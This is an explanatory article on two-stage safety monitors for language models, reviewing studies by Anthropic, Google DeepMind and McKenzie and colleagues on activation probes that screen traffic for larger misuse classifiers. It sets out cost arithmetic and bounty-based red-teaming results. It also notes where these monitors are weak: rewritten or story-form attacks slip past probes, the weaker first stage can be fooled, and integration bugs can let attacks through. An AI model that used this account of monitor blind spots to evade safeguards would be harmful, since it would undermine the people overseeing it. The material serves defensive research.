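A cascade runs a probe, which takes little compute, on everything and a larger classifier only on what the probe flags. Because a flag from the probe leads only to a second check, the operator can set the probe's threshold low enough to catch most of the harm.

### The arithmetic of two stages

Suppose a probe passes on 10% of harmless exchanges, and the second classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless exchanges it sees. Together they stop 0.10 × 0.005 = 0.0005, or 0.05%, of harmless exchanges. Detection rates multiply in the same way. If the probe passes on 90% of harmful exchanges and the second classifier flags 90% of those, the cascade catches 81%. With 100 harmful exchanges in a million, the numbers are:

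| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 999,900 | 100 |
| Passed on by the probe | 99,990 | 90 |
| Stopped by the second classifier | 500 | 81 |

On its own, the probe would wrongly stop almost 100,000 answers at this threshold. The second stage removes nearly all of those mistakes but loses nine correct detections. The ten harmful exchanges that the probe misses never reach the second stage, so even a perfect second classifier would raise the number of correct detections only to 90.

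The 0.5% is a rate among exchanges that already look suspicious, so a developer can't measure it on ordinary traffic. However, if the second classifier alone makes the final decision, adding a probe screen can only remove flags. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of all harmless traffic when it runs on everything will therefore wrongly flag at most 0.1% in a cascade. That rate falls to 0.05% only if the probe screens out half of the classifier's false alarms.

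The cost per exchange is

C = C₁ + f · C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of traffic passed on. With a nearly free probe and f at 10%, the cascade costs about a tenth as much as running the second classifier on everything.

### Harm that never reaches the second stage

A weak first stage can miss many attacks that the second stage would catch, as results from a related field, the screening of website traffic, show. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested a cascade in which a lightweight first stage forwarded the 20% of requests it ranked as most suspicious to Jev, the commercial classifier that Mishra and colleagues also tested. With thresholds set so that every version flagged about 5% of harmless requests, Jev alone flagged 99% of one family of attacks that was absent from the training data. The cascade flagged 79% of these attacks with a small language model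 as the first stage, and only 19% with a simpler model based on short sequences of text.

The cascade did much better on that family, flagging 97%, when its first stage was a set of rules that used no attack data. But with the same rules, it flagged only 29% of attacks that bypass a login, because the rules detected nothing unusual in most of those requests. The false-alarm rate was about the same in all these versions, so it didn't reveal the drop in detection. A developer has to test the first stage separately on attacks unlike those in its training data.

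Another option is to give the first stage an easier task. *Exstill* (2026) describes OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse on its GPT-5 thinking models, which start with a fast classifier that checks only the topic. A reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the answer. A topic is presumably harder to disguise than a purpose, but this design also sends ordinary biology questions to the reasoning model, which uses more compute.

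### Two early studies

Anthropic's first detailed test of a probe as a screen was a 2025 study of prompts about biological weapons, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested two kinds of monitor that reuse the main model's computation. The first kind was linear probes, and the second was a retrained copy of the model's last layer that shares all the earlier layers with the main model. They trained both kinds on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. For comparison, they also trained separate classifiers that needed 0.6% to 25% as much compute to run as the main model.

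The single retrained layer detected attacks about as well as the 25% classifier. The better probes performed between the 2% and 9% classifiers. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest classifier, because a dangerous passage in a long prompt has little effect on the average.

The study also tested these monitors as a first stage before a classifier as large as the main model. Both the retrained layer and a probe with a moving average reduced computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of detection. When total computation had to stay below 5% of what the large classifier uses, the probe was the best first stage. The exact savings are uncertain because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture secret and the study uses illustrative figures for computation.

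At some settings the two stages together did slightly better than the large classifier alone. This can happen when the stages make different mistakes, since the screen then removes more of the large classifier's false alarms than of its correct detections. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the advantage might disappear under attack, because a user who can reliably fool the weaker screen never reaches the large classifier. Their test included 2,500 prompts from human attackers, but those attackers had been targeting a different system.

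*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) studied a different way of choosing which cases get a second check. The probe used activations from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, to flag conversations in which a bad answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Such conversations need not be harmful, so the results are better evidence about cascades than about detecting misuse.

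At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues considered both rates too low for a monitor that acts on users directly. The probe caught far more at false-positive rates of 20 to 40%, and a probe that only screens conversations for a larger classifier can operate much closer to that range.

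Each cascade sent a second monitor only the conversations where the probe was least certain, then averaged the two scores. Using a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model with the probe on the least certain 40% of cases worked as well as using that model alone on all of them. In general, cascades matched the larger monitors with a half to a third of the compute. Adding a 1-billion-parameter model that was worse than the probe still improved the result, which again suggests that the two kinds of monitor make different mistakes. No cascade beat the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

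"Least certain" meant closest to the median score. That worked on this test because half of the conversations were high-stakes, so the median lay near the boundary between the two groups. On a public chatbot where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the median exchange is ordinary. Sending the middle 10% to the larger classifier would fill it with harmless traffic and leave out the most suspicious cases. An operator would need to send the exchanges with the highest scores, or those in a band around the probe's decision threshold.

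The first-stage probe can also be improved once it is in use, with a small number of labelled examples. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report in a summary of the work that 32 labelled examples from the target setting raised the probe's average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it in three steps, which together make up Constitutional Classifiers++.

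The first step was the exchange classifier, which reads answers together with their prompts. It assesses the prompt on arrival, then reassesses the conversation as the model writes each batch of tokens. The researchers fine-tuned it from Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It needed no special training for this role, since the existing type of prompt classifier already worked well on whole exchanges. But it cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair of classifiers, in which a smaller model checked the answers.

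The second step was a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The smaller one screened everything and cost about a third as much to run as the larger one, which was based on the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The cost fell by a factor of 5.4. More than half of that saving came from updating the large classifier, which alone made it three times cheaper to run. The two-stage design accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

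The small classifier now used about 77% of the compute because it ran on everything, so the obvious third step was to replace it with a probe. If the earlier pair of classifiers uses 100 units of compute, the cascade uses 27.8, about 6.4 of them in the second stage. The probe adds almost nothing and passes on 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%, which reduces the second stage to about 3.5 units. Cunningham and colleagues report the same figure for the whole system, which is about one-fortieth of what the single exchange classifier uses and one-eighth of what the cascade uses without a probe.

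For exchanges that the probe passes on, the final version calculates

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

from the two scores before the sigmoid. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25, so the classifier's doubts just outweigh the probe's suspicion. With a classifier score of −2, the result would be 0.2.

The researchers kept the probe's score because it improved detection. On their collection of past attacks, the probe and the Haiku classifier together missed fewer attacks than either did alone, or than two text classifiers did together. The probe's ranking of the attacks also differed more from the Haiku classifier's ranking than the other text classifier's did. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to compare the pairs, which makes every pair look slightly better than it is. For the probe and the Haiku classifier,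 however, equal weights worked almost as well.

On the same collection, a probe-first cascade detected more than the Haiku classifier with a hundredth of the compute. Nearly all of the cascade's compute goes to the second stage, which implies that the probe passed on only about 1% of exchanges. In the live system, the probe passed on more than five times that share, so the cascade used closer to one-eighteenth of the compute needed to run the second stage on every exchange.

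According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the company's original classifiers. The percentage would be higher for a smaller model, because the second classifier would still need the same amount of compute.

### Red-teaming the four versions

Testing a system on past attacks shows little about how it holds up against people trying to defeat it. For each version, Anthropic gave outside testers access to the protected model and eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and asked them to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight. The maximum reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign.

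Language models graded the answers against a list of the information an unprotected model gave. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as the unprotected model's. A strategy that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

| System | Relative compute | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Strategies that worked on all eight |
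|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. The four complete successes against the oldest version took an average of 27 hours each, by the testers' own account, and the one complete success against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

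Cunningham and colleagues call the final system the most robust of the four, but the vulnerability counts are too small to establish that. If every query were an independent attempt, a system as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade would show at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about 48% of the time, and one as vulnerable as the oldest version would do so about 12% of the time. A safer conclusion is that replacing the small classifier with a probe saved a great deal of compute without an obvious loss of robustness.

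The campaigns also differed in ways that make the rates hard to compare. The four versions protected three different Claude models. For the last two, Anthropic replaced half the questions, changed the rewards, and showed testers the old questions with their grading criteria. This extra help probably made the testers more effective. If so, the rates understate how well the later systems did.

A bounty programme also can't rule out success by stronger attackers. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues say that experts outside the programme found strategies that worked universally against the two-stage cascade, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. So the zero in that row of the table means only that the bounty testers found no such strategy, and the zero for the final system needs the same caution.

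Anthropic argues that a model's internal states are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. McKenzie and colleagues, however, advise against relying on a single probe for critical decisions, because attacks aimed at linear probes are known to work. Many of those attacks require access to the model's weights, which Claude's users don't have, so both views may be right for the cases they concern.

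During development, Anthropic found that bugs in the software around the two classifiers could let attacks through. A cascade has more connections that can fail than a single classifier does, so developers need to test the whole system as well as its parts.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the same combination against a different kind of misuse, training probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read the prompt but not the answer. These requests are hard for any monitor to recognise because a request to exploit a weakness can look much like a request to fix one, and both can look like ordinary programming.

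The main difficulty was prompt length. The attacks in the training data had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while Gemini accepts about a million, and the harmless long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000. A probe that averages its scores over all tokens is nearly useless at that length. If 100 tokens score 5 and the other 999,900 score −1, the average is −0.9994, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Attention probes, which learn to give some tokens more weight than others, had the same problem to a lesser degree.

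Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but gives a long prompt more chances to trigger the probe by accident. The researchers' solution was to combine the two approaches. Their selected probe first puts each token's activations through a small neural network. It then calculates an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens:

v̄_t = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, αⱼ is its learned weight, and the sums cover the ten tokens ending at t. The probe takes the highest window average, so a short dangerous passage can raise the score however long the rest of the prompt is. The probe has ten sets of weights, called heads. A simpler design, MultiMax, takes the highest token score for each head and adds these scores together.

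The table gives error rates for four probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received a written instruction to classify the prompts. The first three columns show false-positive rates, and the last three show the share of attacks missed.

| Detector | Short ordinary prompts | Short legitimate security questions | Long harmless prompts | Short attacks | Long attacks | Attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
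| Linear probe, average | 1.05% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 16.8% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The selected probe missed only 3% of long attacks, although its training included no long prompts. An ordinary attention probe trained directly on long prompts missed 1.3%, but training it took 22 times the resources. The new design probably helps mainly with long prompts. On public datasets of short texts, the ordinary attention probe applied to the open model Gemma 2 did as well as any of the new probes.

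To compare detectors on one scale, Kramár and colleagues averaged each detector's error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on difficult harmless prompts. The weights apply to rates, so the tenfold difference between the first two does not hold for individual errors. If harmless prompts are 10,000 times as common as attacks, one missed attack counts as much as 1,000 false alarms on ordinary prompts.

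By this measure, the selected probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. There was a good reason to combine them because they had different weaknesses. The probe wrongly flagged half as many legitimate security questions as Flash but missed twice as many rewritten attacks.

The Gemini cascade uses two thresholds. The probe passes prompts that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to Flash. Anthropic's probe can't flag anything by itself, which protects users from its false alarms but means that even the most obvious attacks need a second check.

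With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the cascade had a lower measured error than either detector alone. Kramár and colleagues also report beating Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. That result probably comes from a different setting, because sending 8% of prompts to Flash should cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, unless those prompts are unusually short. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the improvement in accuracy is uncertain, but the saving is much larger than any plausible error in measuring it.

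The study helped Google put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses, but its error rates come from prepared test sets, not from the deployed monitor. There is reason for caution about what that monitor can stop, because the selected probe missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks and the researchers say their methods do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

The Claude and Gemini results all come from the companies that built the systems. Cunningham and colleagues published their paper at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference, but outsiders can't rerun the main experiments in either study without the companies' models, training data and user traffic. McKenzie and colleagues used open models and released their code and synthetic data, so other researchers can check the savings they report.
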